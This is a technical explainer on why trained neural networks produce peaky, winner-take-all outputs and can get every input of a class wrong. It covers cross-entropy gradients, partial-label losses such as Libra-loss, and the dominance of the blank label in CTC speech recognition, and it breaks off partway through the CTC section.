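# Peaky, winner-take-all outputs in trained models and total error on a class of inputs

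## What a peaky output is, and how a model can fail on a whole class of inputs

Most neural networks that classify images, transcribe speech or write text assign a probability to every possible output for each input. An output distribution is peaky when most of the probability is on one output. Peaky outputs are common in trained models and often harmless, since good training should make a model nearly certain when the right answer is clear. In some settings, though, training pushes a model towards near-certainty in an output that is wrong for a whole group of inputs. The model then fails on every input in the group, even in cases where different parameter values would have given a perfect solution. Researchers have seen this failure in speech recognition, in classification with rare categories and in the reinforcement learning of language models. Peakiness causes the failure in some of these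 cases and only accompanies it in others, and telling them apart takes a little mathematics.

### From scores to probabilities, and from errors to updates

A network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. For logits z_1 to z_K,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing, while multiplying them by five widens the gaps and raises the first probability to 0.993. The name dates to 1989, when Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, called the function a differentiable generalisation of the "winner-take-all" operation of picking the maximum. Unlike that operation, softmax preserves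 the order of all the scores and never gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so if one output ends up with nearly all the probability, it is because of how training moved the logits.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy. If y_j is the target probability of output j, the loss is

L = −Σ_j y_j log p_j.

When a label specifies a single right answer, the target is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first output is right and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

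The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives what that step looks like at the logits. Since log p_j equals z_j minus log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the targets sum to one, the loss becomes

L = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − Σ_j y_j z_j.

Differentiating the first term with respect to z_j gives exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j again. The second term gives y_j. So

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j,

the model's probability minus the target probability. Suppose the second of the three outputs is the right one. The gradients are then 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, and one step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, changes the probabilities to 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. In a real network the logits depend on weights further back, and the chain rule carries the same difference to them.

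This gradient is zero only when the probabilities match the targets, and it is largest for a confident mistake. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, the gradient on its logit is −0.999, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. Cross-entropy with clear labels therefore works against confident errors, but training can still end in them.

### Measuring peakiness

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) uses three measures of peakiness: the probability of the most likely output, the total probability of the ten most likely, and the entropy of the distribution. Entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. The paper's translation model chose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 30,715. The table applies the measures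 to three invented distributions over a vocabulary of that size, using natural logarithms for entropy.

| Distribution | Top output | Top ten | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every token equally likely | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 10.33 |
| Sharp: 0.99 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Ten tokens with 0.1 each | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The third row shows that the measures can disagree. Its ten equal favourites make the distribution look as concentrated as possible by joint mass, but no single output leads. In the sharp distribution, nearly all of the 0.16 entropy comes from the tail, which holds only 1% of the probability.

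The entropy level that signals trouble depends on the system. Choshen and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.45 in their translation model before reward training and 2.82 after it. In a simulation of a single distribution, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, which made the distribution nearly deterministic. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, started at 0.188 and fell to 0.070 over 250 steps, and had stopped exploring by then. The same account describes the healthy state as "a peaked distribution that still keeps alternatives alive", so even practitioners who watch for collapse do not want a flat output.

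### Certainty, dominance and total error

All three measures describe the output for one input. Averaging them over many inputs gives a typical level of certainty, but doesn't show whether the peaks fall on the same output. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits perfectly would be near-certain on every image, but its peaks would be spread over ten different answers.

A model shows dominance across inputs when the same output keeps ranking first, whatever the input. A natural measure is the share of inputs on which a given output ranks first. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) computed this share in *Initial Guessing Bias* by passing photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained image networks. When the networks' internal functions were tanh activations and average pooling, the guesses most often split evenly between the two classes. When they were ReLU activations and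 max pooling, a network usually labelled either all the photographs or none of them "dog". Dominance doesn't require confidence, so an output that ranks first on every input with a probability of only 0.51 is still completely dominant.

A model has total error on a class of inputs when it gets every input in that class wrong. A class here is a group of inputs that share the same right answer or the same features. Complete dominance, where the model gives the same output for every input, causes total error on every class with a different right answer. Francazi and colleagues give an upper bound on accuracy when dominance is partial. If there are N equally common classes and a fraction G of the guesses go to the most-guessed class, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − (G − 1/N), because only 1/N of the inputs belong to that class and any guesses beyond that share must be wrong. With two classes and every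 guess on one of them, the upper bound is 50%. Total error can also occur without a dominant output. For example, a model that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has total error on both classes.

Overall accuracy can hide all this. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write the accuracy of a yes-or-no classifier as a weighted mean,

accuracy = π × (accuracy on positives) + (1 − π) × (accuracy on negatives),

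where π is the share of positive cases. A rule that always answers "no" has accuracy 0 on positives and 1 on negatives. At π = 0.01 its overall accuracy is 0.990, while the unweighted mean of the two class accuracies, known as balanced accuracy, is 0.500. The problem does not need a very rare class. In a test with fourteen equally common classes, a model can get every member of one class wrong and still score 92.9%. A milder real case appears in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025): the language model Llama-2-13B reached 88% on a fourteen-class task but only 28% on the class "Nature".

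Complete failures also occur in applied work. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with cross-entropy to answer whether a caller was at high risk. After three passes through the training data, their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered "no" to all 60 test calls. It was 70% accurate but missed all 18 high-risk callers. After ten passes it found five of them (27.8%), so at least part of the failure was temporary. The failure can also occur without fine-tuning, since a much larger model found none of the 18 before fine-tuning and 12 afterwards. Models can also answer "yes" every time, as two of the smaller text-classification models did on a second question, where 52% of calls were positive.

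A model with total error on a class may still carry information about that class in the probabilities behind its answers. Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, trained four tree-based models on loan applications, about 8% of which ended in default. Three of the four scored 91.9% accuracy and identified 0.0% of defaulters. But when comparing a random defaulter with a random non-defaulter, these three models gave the defaulter the higher risk score between 64% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Defaulters tended to score higher than non-defaulters, but not high enough to pass the threshold at which the model answers "default".

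### Wrong on every B without being sure of A

The simplest model with total error ignores its input. It has two possible outputs, A and B, and its only parameters are the output biases b_A and b_B, which serve as the logits for every input. In the training data, 90% of examples are labeled A and 10% are labeled B.

If both biases start at zero, each output has a probability of 0.5. The average gradient is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 on b_A and 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 on b_B. One step of size 1 moves the biases to 0.4 and −0.4 and raises the probability of A to 0.69. A is now the top output for every input, so every B is wrong. Further steps raise the probability of A ever more slowly until it reaches 0.9, where the gradient is zero and the gap between the biases is log 9, about 2.2. In every hundred examples, the ninety A's then each have a gradient of −0.1 on b_A, and the ten B's each have a gradient of +0.9,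 so their sums of −9 and +9 cancel.

The finished model is right on every A and wrong on every B, which makes it 90% accurate. It is not near-certain, since its entropy is 0.33 out of a maximum of 0.69 for two outputs, and its probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data. Any probability for A above one half is enough to cause total error on B, so the output doesn't have to be peaky. If the labels were split 51 to 49, the same model would give A a probability of 0.51 and still get every B wrong.

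Peakiness does change the result of sampling. If the model draws its answer at random from its own probabilities instead of taking the top one, it gets a B right one time in ten, and overall accuracy drops from 90% to 82%. A peaky version with 0.999 on A would get a B right once in a thousand draws. That difference matters a great deal for training methods that learn from sampled answers.

Larger networks can pass through the same state before reaching a better one. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed that networks first learn the best constant answer, which matches the label frequencies and ignores the input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for a simplified class of networks with bias terms and also observed it in image networks, including one trained with cross-entropy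 on two digits, one twice as common as the other.

The bias-only model stays in that state because it has no feature that distinguishes A inputs from B inputs. Suppose we add a feature x that is +1 for A inputs and −1 for B inputs, with a weight w that starts at zero. A's lead over B is then b + wx, where b is the gap between the biases, and the model can now classify every input correctly. At the old resting point, the gradient on w is 0.9 × (−0.1) × (+1) + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−1) = −0.18, so gradient descent raises w. Once w exceeds b, the model classifies every B input correctly. Training with cross-entropy therefore corrects the error without further intervention when the labels are clear and the model has a usable feature.

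### What has to be added for the error to last

So a lasting total error in a model that could do better requires further conditions. One is an early lead, which can come from label frequencies, as in the example, or from chance. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, describe large untrained networks that give a few classes high probability and all others close to zero. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports strong preferences for particular next tokens in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and finds faint traces of them after further training. However, an early lead alone has little effect on the final result. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments on balanced data, training removed the initial bias, and a stronger bias only took longer to disappear.

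The lead has to grow, and ordinary cross-entropy limits that growth. With two outputs, A's lead rises while its probability is below its target and falls once it is above. A wrong output's lead can keep growing only if the training signal shifts towards whichever output is ahead. This can happen with losses that count several outputs as correct, such as connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which is used in speech recognition. It can also happen when a model learns from sampled answers, because likelier answers are sampled more often and rewarding them makes them likelier still. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) endorses this common explanation but also reports an experiment that gives every sample a reward of −1. Likely answers are then penalized most, which should flatten the distribution. The paper's theory still predicts that entropy falls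 on average, through rare but pronounced drops, and the experiment produced such drops, so the feedback explanation is probably correct but incomplete.

A lead on some inputs can hurt others only if the inputs share parameters. An output bias is the simplest example of a shared direction, which is a change of parameters that moves the output for many inputs the same way. When A examples raise b_A, they raise the score of A on every B input by the same amount. Rubruck and colleagues found that image networks without bias terms still moved toward giving the same output for every input early in training, because ordinary images are similar enough that an update on one changes the outputs for the rest. This tendency disappeared when they placed each digit class in a separate region of a larger image, so that the classes had nothing in common.

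Finally, the corrective gradient must fade while the error remains. Cross-entropy avoids this by using the logarithm of the probability. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) shows that the derivative of an output's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 that is about 0.001, a thousandth of the cross-entropy gradient. An objective that rewards probability directly, as expected reward does, therefore gives its weakest correction when a wrong output already has nearly all the probability. Pellegrino and colleagues saw a related failure in two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, which could stop steering training when the network began with a strong bias. Sampling makes the problem worse, because a right answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand draws, and until it does there is no reward to learn from.

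## Several acceptable answers: how a small early lead takes all the probability

Ordinary cross-entropy corrects a confident mistake because each training example specifies one right answer. Some training data instead gives each input an acceptable set of outputs, all of which count as right during training. Gradient descent on such data tends to put all the probability on one member of the set, usually the one that was slightly more probable at the start.

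### Two kinds of acceptable set

With partial labels, exactly one member of the set is right, but nobody knows which. *Better Exploration for Symbolic Supervision* (Zombori, 2025) gives the example of a dog photograph whose annotators could only narrow the breed down to a few candidates. With disjunctive supervision, every member of the set is right and the model has to produce only one, such as one of several safe paths between two points.

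Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* that the training data looks the same under partial labels and disjunctive supervision. At test time, an answer must match the hidden true label under partial labels, but any member of the set counts as correct under disjunctive supervision.

A common loss for both is the set likelihood loss. If S is the acceptable set and P is the total probability that the model gives to it, then

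L = −log P, where P = Σ_{i in S} p_i.

With a single acceptable output, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Connectionist temporal classification is another case, where the acceptable set contains every possible timing of the right transcript. The loss depends only on the total probability of the acceptable outputs, so probabilities of 0.45 and 0.45 on two of them give the same loss as 0.90 and 0, but gradient descent favours the uneven split.

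### Why the leader pulls away

Writing the softmax out in full turns the loss into a difference of two logarithms:

L = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − log Σ_{i in S} exp(z_i).

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is p_j, as before. The second term contributes only when j is acceptable, and its derivative is then exp(z_j) divided by the sum over the set, which equals p_j/P. The gradient is therefore

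∂L/∂z_j = p_j − p_j/P = −p_j(1 − P)/P if j is acceptable,

∂L/∂z_j = p_j if it is not.

This is still a probability minus a target, but the target for an acceptable output is now p_j/P, the model's own probability rescaled so that the set sums to one. An output that is already likely gets a higher target and a larger push. (Training on expected reward, which raises P itself and not its logarithm, gives a push of p_j(1 − P), in the same proportions.)

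Subtracting the gradients for two acceptable outputs A and B shows what happens to their ratio. In one step of size λ, log(p_A/p_B) grows by

λ(p_A − p_B)(1 − P)/P.

If A is ahead, its lead grows until the acceptable answers together have all the probability. If the two answers are exactly equal, neither pulls ahead.

Suppose that A and B are acceptable, C is not, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. Then P is 0.30 and (1 − P)/P is 2.33. The gradients are −0.583 on A, −0.117 on B and +0.700 on C, so a step of size 1 on the logits moves the probabilities to 0.526, 0.066 and 0.408. Both acceptable outputs gain probability, but A goes from five times as likely as B to eight times as likely.

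### The winner-take-all theorem

Zombori and colleagues study a model with a single linear layer followed by softmax, trained by gradient descent on one example. They prove that if one acceptable output starts out more likely than the other acceptable outputs, its probability tends to 1 as training continues. If several acceptable outputs tie exactly for the lead, they end up sharing the probability equally, but random starting weights make an exact tie very unlikely.

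The proof starts from the ratio formula, which shows that the leader's advantage over the other acceptable outputs never shrinks. The gradients on the logits sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. No finite set of logits has a zero gradient, so training cannot settle at finite values, and at least one logit must grow without bound. That logit must belong to an acceptable output, because the logits of unacceptable outputs only fall. If the leader starts out c times as likely as another acceptable output, with c greater than 1, its logit rises at least c times as much in every step. The gap between the two logits therefore grows without bound, whether or not the trailing logit keeps rising.

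The theorem describes the limit of training, but real training stops earlier. With very small steps, exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) stays constant, so we can calculate the probabilities during training. In the example above, A has 0.998 and B about 0.002 by the time C has fallen to 0.0001. If A, B and C start at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 instead, A has 0.69 and B has 0.31 at the same point. The set had most of the probability from the beginning, so the factor (1 − P)/P was small and the gap between A and B grew little. Strong peakiness requires both a lead and substantial probability still outside the set.

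The theorem also doesn't cover networks with hidden layers or data with more than one example. Zombori and colleagues tested a network with ten hidden layers on the three-output problem and found much the same behaviour. The model converged to whichever of A or B started ahead. Interactions between examples are harder to account for, and most of the damage comes from them.

### When the early leader is the wrong answer

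On a single input with disjunctive supervision, winner-take-all does no harm, since the winner is an acceptable answer. But with partial labels, if the true label happens to start with a lower probability than another member of the set, the model becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer while its training loss falls towards zero.

Even when more examples rule out a candidate, training can still favor it. Suppose the same input appears twice in the training data, once with the acceptable set {A, B} and once with {A, C}. Only A satisfies both. But if the model starts with probability 0.01 on A, 0.44 on B and 0.55 on C, the average gradient raises B's logit about five times as much as A's, because the {A, B} example mostly promotes B and the {A, C} example mostly promotes C.

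Zombori and colleagues ran this experiment from deliberately bad starting points. They first trained the model for 20 steps with {B, C} as the acceptable set, to put B and C ahead, and then for 200 steps on the two real examples. With three possible outputs, the model still found A, though usually more slowly than with the alternative loss they propose. They then added outputs that were never acceptable. The model trained with the set likelihood loss missed A in 6 of 30 trials with 10 outputs, and in all 10 trials with 100 outputs. If A is the true label, those last ten models have total error on this input, even though A fitted every example.

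Bad local optima, which the paper blames for the misses, can't be the whole explanation. For a single input, the loss is a convex function of the probabilities, so there is no bad local minimum as long as the logits can move freely. When B and C each have a probability of about one half, the average gradient on A's logit is roughly −p_A. A's logit still rises, but if A's probability is 0.001, 200 steps of size 1 raise it by only about 0.2. Some or all of the failed runs may have been recovering too slowly to finish in 200 steps, which has the same result as a bad local optimum when training steps are limited. The paper also shows that large steps can make the model swing back and forth between B and C.

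A second experiment shows that the failure can occur without a deliberately biased starting point. The same input appeared in ten examples, and there were 100 possible outputs. One output was acceptable in all ten examples, and ten others were each acceptable in nine. Zombori and colleagues trained a small network from 1,000 random starting points. With the set likelihood loss, the network rarely learned the output that was acceptable in all ten.

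A small lead is enough because of how the gradient depends on probability. Early in training, when the sets of acceptable answers have little of the probability, the upward push on an output is roughly proportional to its current probability times the share of examples in which it is acceptable. An output acceptable in nine examples out of ten rises faster than the right one, which is acceptable in all of them, if it starts more than about 11% more likely. An output acceptable in one example out of ten would need to start more than ten times as likely.

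Different inputs can interfere with each other in the same way, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Zombori's lecture slides *Learning from Constraints* (2025) use two images as an example. The candidates are Leonardo and Galileo for the first, and Leonardo and Darwin for the second. For both images, the untrained model gives Leonardo half the probability it gives the other candidate. Training on each image separately leads to Galileo for the first and Darwin for the second. Training on both together can lead to any combination, because each update for one image also shifts the output for the other.

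### Libra-loss: equal pushes for all acceptable outputs

Two acceptable outputs keep the same ratio if their logits rise by the same amount. Zombori and colleagues therefore looked for a loss with the same gradient on every acceptable logit. For a set of k outputs, their Libra-loss is

L = log(1 − P) − (1/k) Σ_{i in S} log p_i.

The first term penalises probability outside the set, and the second is the average cross-entropy over its members. Each term contains the logarithm of the softmax denominator, with opposite signs, so the denominators cancel and leave

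L = log Σ_{j not in S} exp(z_j) − (1/k) Σ_{i in S} z_i.

The gradient is now −1/k on every acceptable logit and p_j/(1 − P) on each of the others. In the earlier example, A and B each have a gradient of −0.5, and C has a gradient of +1. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities from 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70 to 0.548, 0.110 and 0.342, and A is still exactly five times as likely as B. The ratios between acceptable answers are guaranteed to stay exactly the same only for a single linear layer. In deeper networks they drift, but much less than under the set likelihood loss.

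Libra-loss is close to being the only solution. Zombori and colleagues prove that any smooth loss that preserves these ratios, depends only on the acceptable probabilities and treats all outputs alike must be a function of Libra-loss and k. Keeping the ratios among the unacceptable outputs constant as well leads to a different loss, which they call Sag-loss:

L = (1/(m − k)) Σ_{j not in S} log p_j − (1/k) Σ_{i in S} log p_i,

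where m is the number of possible outputs. The softmax denominators cancel here too, and what remains is linear in the logits. Its gradient never shrinks, so the logits keep growing until the arithmetic becomes unstable, and the researchers had to add a penalty on large logits.

Libra-loss has a milder version of this problem, because the push on each acceptable output stays at 1/k even after the set has nearly all the probability. This makes training fast. From the same start, Libra-loss took 14 steps to push C below 0.0001, compared with 8,374 for the set likelihood loss. The constant push also led to overfitting on real images, so Zombori and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 − P in their later experiments. If gradient descent treats that factor as a constant, the total push on the acceptable outputs is 1 − P, as it is under the set likelihood loss. The only remaining difference is that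 Libra-loss divides this push equally among the acceptable outputs, while the set likelihood loss divides it in proportion to their current probabilities.

Another way to avoid winner-take-all is to train the model to split probability evenly among the acceptable outputs, using what Zombori and colleagues call the uniform loss. Unlike Libra-loss, it keeps pulling those outputs back to equal probability even when other examples have given good reason to prefer one of them.

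### How much the change of loss helps

On the ten-example problem, training with Libra-loss reached the right output from 95.5% of the random starts, compared with 99.9% for Sag-loss and 79.7% for the uniform loss. Libra-loss was also more robust on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, when the researchers added many wrong labels or made the same wrong labels recur often.

The largest gains on realistic data came from rule learning, a natural case of disjunctive supervision. Suppose a database lists Alice and Bob in group 1, and the task is to find a rule that implies both are authors. "Everyone is an author", "everyone in group 1 is an author" and "everyone aged 45 is an author" all work for Alice. Bob is 34, so the age rule fails for him. If Joe and Lola, in group 2, are known not to be authors, only the group 1 rule is left.

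Zombori and colleagues tested this on five versions of a conference database. For facts not used in training, Libra-loss put 87% to 98% of the probability on acceptable rules, while the set likelihood loss put 32% to 83% there. On a much harder database about Norwegian petroleum, the figures were 44% and 10%. In two of the five conference versions, however, Libra-loss also put more probability on rules that the negative examples excluded.

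Results on five standard partial-label datasets were more mixed. Three are for naming faces (Lost, Soccer Player and Yahoo! News), one is for recognising objects (MSRCv2), and one is for classifying birdsong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Set likelihood, linear model | Libra-loss, linear model | Set likelihood, small network | Libra-loss, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 61.6 | 69.8 | 53.1 | 59.7 |
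| MSRCv2 | 41.3 | 42.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| BirdSong | 70.9 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Soccer Player | 53.2 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Yahoo! News | 64.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

With the linear model, Libra-loss did clearly worse on BirdSong and Yahoo! News. This is awkward because the linear model is the only case where both the winner-take-all theorem and the ratio guarantee are exact. Removing the bias evidently makes results worse on some data. With the small network, Libra-loss did better on all five datasets, although the difference on Soccer Player and Yahoo! News was no larger than the variation between test splits. Sag-loss mostly did worse than Libra-loss, but it did slightly better on Soccer Player with the small network, where it reached 53.7%.

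### Changing the outputs instead of the loss

Winner-take-all behavior depends on the acceptable answers having separate logits in one softmax. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) uses a different arrangement with the same loss. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with logical rules. A typical system learns only whether a rule holds, so every combination of facts that satisfies the rule is acceptable.

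One example is a toy traffic light with a red and a green lamp. A handwritten 1 means a lamp is on, a handwritten 0 means it is off, and at most one lamp may be on. The network receives both images, but the training label indicates only whether the pair obeys the rule. A legal pair has three acceptable readings: both lamps off, only red on, or only green on. An illegal pair has only one, which is both lamps on.

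A network with one softmax over the four combinations showed the winner-take-all effect over 20 runs. One of the three legal outputs dominated for all legal pairs, whatever the images showed. The researchers then used two separate networks, one per lamp, and multiplied their probabilities to get the probability of each combination. This version identified the correct combination with high probability in all four cases.

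The difference comes from the illegal pairs. In each of them both images show a 1, so both networks learn to recognise a 1. When a legal pair contains a 1, the other image must be a 0, so the networks learn to recognise a 0 too. In the single softmax, learning from illegal pairs doesn't help match the other three outputs to the right images, because those outputs always appear together in the acceptable set. The single softmax therefore fails partly because it lacks information that Libra-loss would not supply.

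Without illegal pairs in the training data, the two-network version failed as well. It answered "both off" for every input, even when both lamps were on. Van Krieken and colleagues had earlier attributed this kind of collapse to the assumption that the lamps are independent, but Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires attribute it to the missing negative examples.

In their reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) argue that the traffic light is too easy a test, because its labels are enough to identify every digit. They used a task in which the label indicates only whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves all the labels correct. With independent digit predictions, all 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence.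 Those 11 models have total error on both digits despite almost perfect accuracy on the labels.

Both readings fit the data equally well in this task, so no choice of loss could reliably lead to the right digits. The best a model can do is give each reading a probability of one half. Independent predictions can't represent this even split. If each digit has a probability of one half of being a 1, all four combinations get one quarter, and the label prediction is no better than a coin toss. A single softmax over the four combinations can represent the split, and van Krieken and colleagues came close to it by training with an even target over the acceptable set. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits was then about 7 percentage points, compared with 55 for the independent model.

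The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Separate predictions help when the data contains enough information to identify the right answer, but they can make the model put nearly all its probability on a guess when the data doesn't.

### When picking one answer is harmless

Under disjunctive supervision, picking one answer is harmless as long as that answer is also acceptable for every other input that the same update affects. For example, a route planner does no worse by always choosing the same one of two safe paths. A choice causes problems when it suits one example but makes another harder to fit, as can happen if the model picks B for an example that accepts {A, B} while another accepts only {A, C}.

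Picking one answer can even be useful under partial labels. Training on the target p_j/P amounts to self-training, in which a model learns from its own current guesses. *What Makes Partial-Label Learning Algorithms Effective?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is equivalent to minimising the set likelihood loss, and found that it works well on standard image benchmarks. In two CIFAR-100 settings it reached 79.4% and 78.2% accuracy, compared with 76.8% and 75.9% for a more elaborate method.

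The feedback helps there because the label that leads early is usually right. In these benchmarks, the true label is in every acceptable set, while each wrong label is in only some of them. Across similar images, training therefore raises the true label's probability most often, and the model tends to learn it first. Zombori and colleagues' hardest tests weaken this advantage by repeating the same wrong labels in most of the sets, which is why the two papers can reach such different conclusions about the same loss.

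Lv and colleagues also argue that wide networks start with almost equal probabilities, so no label has much of a lead. But Francazi and colleagues found that some untrained networks gave nearly all images the same label. A gradual shift from even targets to a single answer still gives the data time to outweigh a small initial lead. When Lv and colleagues made a related method treat the label it currently rated most probable as certain from the outset, accuracy in the harder CIFAR-100 setting fell from 79.6% to 33.2%.

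## Connectionist temporal classification: a proof of 100% error on a simple task

In speech recognition, acceptable sets can be very large, because a recording usually comes with a transcript that doesn't mark when each sound occurs. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced CTC, the set likelihood loss over all possible timings, for such data. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2021) proves that gradient descent on this loss can leave a simple network with a 100% error rate on a task that has a perfect solution.

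### From frames to a transcript

A speech recogniser divides the audio into frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it computes a softmax distribution over labels, usually characters or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). One second of speech has 100 frames but perhaps only 15 characters, so some characters must cover several frames or some frames must have no character. CTC allows both, and uses an extra label, the blank, to mean "no label here".

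An alignment assigns one label to each frame. To turn an alignment into a transcript, the recogniser merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. If B stands for blank, the six-frame alignments ccaatt, BcBaBt and catBBB all give "cat". Double letters, such as the two l's in "hello", need a blank between them, or they would merge into one.

*Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number of valid alignments of U labels to T frames, when no label appears twice in a row, as the binomial coefficient C(T + U, T − U). "Cat" has 84 valid alignments in six frames, and a transcript of 50 labels has about 2 × 10^40 in 100 frames.

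CTC gives each alignment a probability by multiplying the model's probabilities frame by frame. The probability of the transcript is the sum over all valid alignments A,

P = Σ_A Π_t p_t(A_t),

and the loss is L = −log P. Here p_t(A_t) is the probability that the model gives, at frame t, to the label that A has there.

For example, suppose the transcript is the single label a, there are three frames, and the only labels are a and blank (B). The valid alignments are aBB, BaB, BBa, aaB, Baa and aaa. The other two sequences are BBB, which gives an empty transcript, and aBa, which gives "aa". If the model gives each label a probability of 0.5 in every frame, each sequence has a probability of 1/8, so P is 6/8, or 0.75, and the loss is 0.29.

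Adding up 10^40 alignments one at a time would be impossible, but a standard algorithm computes the sum quickly by merging the many alignments that have reached the same point in the transcript by the same frame.

### The soft alignment as a moving target

As with any acceptable set, the gradient is a probability minus a target. For label s at frame t, the target comes from averaging over the valid alignments, each weighted by its share of P:

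∂L/∂z_t(s) = p_t(s) − q_t(s),

where q_t(s) is the total probability of the valid alignments that have s at frame t, divided by P.

The soft alignment q is the model's estimate of which label belongs in each frame, given the transcript. In the three-frame example, the label *a* appears in the middle frame in four of the six valid alignments and in each outer frame in three, so q gives it a target of 0.667 in the middle and 0.5 at the ends.

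Li and Wang (2019), in *Reinterpreting CTC Training as Iterative Fitting*, describe each training step as computing the soft alignment from the current outputs, treating it as fixed frame labels, and taking an ordinary cross-entropy step towards those labels. They call the alignment a "pseudo" ground truth because it changes whenever the model does. This description doesn't alter the training, because the gradients are identical.

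### What "peaky" means for an alignment

A trained CTC model typically gives blank a high probability in most frames and each real label a high probability in only one or two. Blanks occur during speech as well as silence. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) compared CTC alignments with human annotations of 11,025 spoken words and found that a median of 67% of the frames inside a word were blank. How strongly blank dominates varies between models. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) measured the soft alignment of a recent model, trained with a modified version of CTC, on 100 recordings. Blank had a probability above 0.99 in only 34.2% of frames, about half the share expected from earlier work.

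Zeyer and colleagues call an alignment peaky if no other valid alignment contains more of the dominant label. (Their formula requires strictly more than every other alignment, but this would rule out their own example of 99 blanks and one a, which ties with 99 other alignments.) A model has peaky behaviour on a training example if its most probable valid alignments are all peaky. For the one-label transcript, this means the most probable valid alignments each contain a single a and blanks everywhere else.

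A model can meet this definition even when its output has high entropy. Suppose a model gives blank a probability of 0.51 in every frame. Replacing an a with a blank then always makes an alignment slightly more probable, so the best valid alignments have only one a. The model is therefore peaky in Zeyer and colleagues' sense, although it gives a and blank nearly equal probabilities in every frame.

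Measurements on real speech models also separate the two properties. In *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025) call models with a lot of blank "peaky over time" and models with near-certain outputs "peaky over state". A standard CTC model had an average blank probability of 88.6% and an entropy of 2.8 over the valid alignments of the known transcript. A variant that assumes evenly spaced labels had almost the same blank probability, 88.5%, but an entropy of 14.2. Zeyer and colleagues' definition is closer to peakiness over time.

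### Blank wins the count

Zeyer and colleagues' explanation starts with a count of alignments that doesn't involve the audio. For the one-label transcript, now with five frames, every valid alignment is a run of one or more a's with any number of blanks, including none, before and after it. There are 15 such alignments with five slots each, or 75 slots in total. The table shows how many alignments have each label at each frame.

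| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Blank | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 40 |

Blank fills 40 of the 75 slots, or 53%, although a is ahead in the three middle frames.

Blank's advantage grows with the number of frames, T. A valid alignment is fixed by the first and last frames of its run of a's. Two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart, so in a long input the a's fill about a third of the slots and blank fills about two thirds. Blank's exact share is 2(T − 1)/(3T). Blank also leads in a larger share of the individual frames as T grows, from 4 of 8 frames to 90 of 100.

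Blank loses its advantage in very short inputs. It ties with *a* when there are four frames and falls behind when there are three, so Zeyer and colleagues' remark that blank is always the dominant label in CTC needs an exception for these cases.

Blank's lead over any single label is larger in longer transcripts, because the same blank symbol can appear before, between and after the labels. With ten different labels in 100 frames, blank fills 47% of the slots and each label fills 5.3%.

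### From a small lead to a larger one

If an untrained model gives every label the same probability, all valid alignments are equally probable. The soft alignment then weights each label at each frame by the number of valid alignments that place it there. The model's first targets therefore favour blank, whatever the audio contains.

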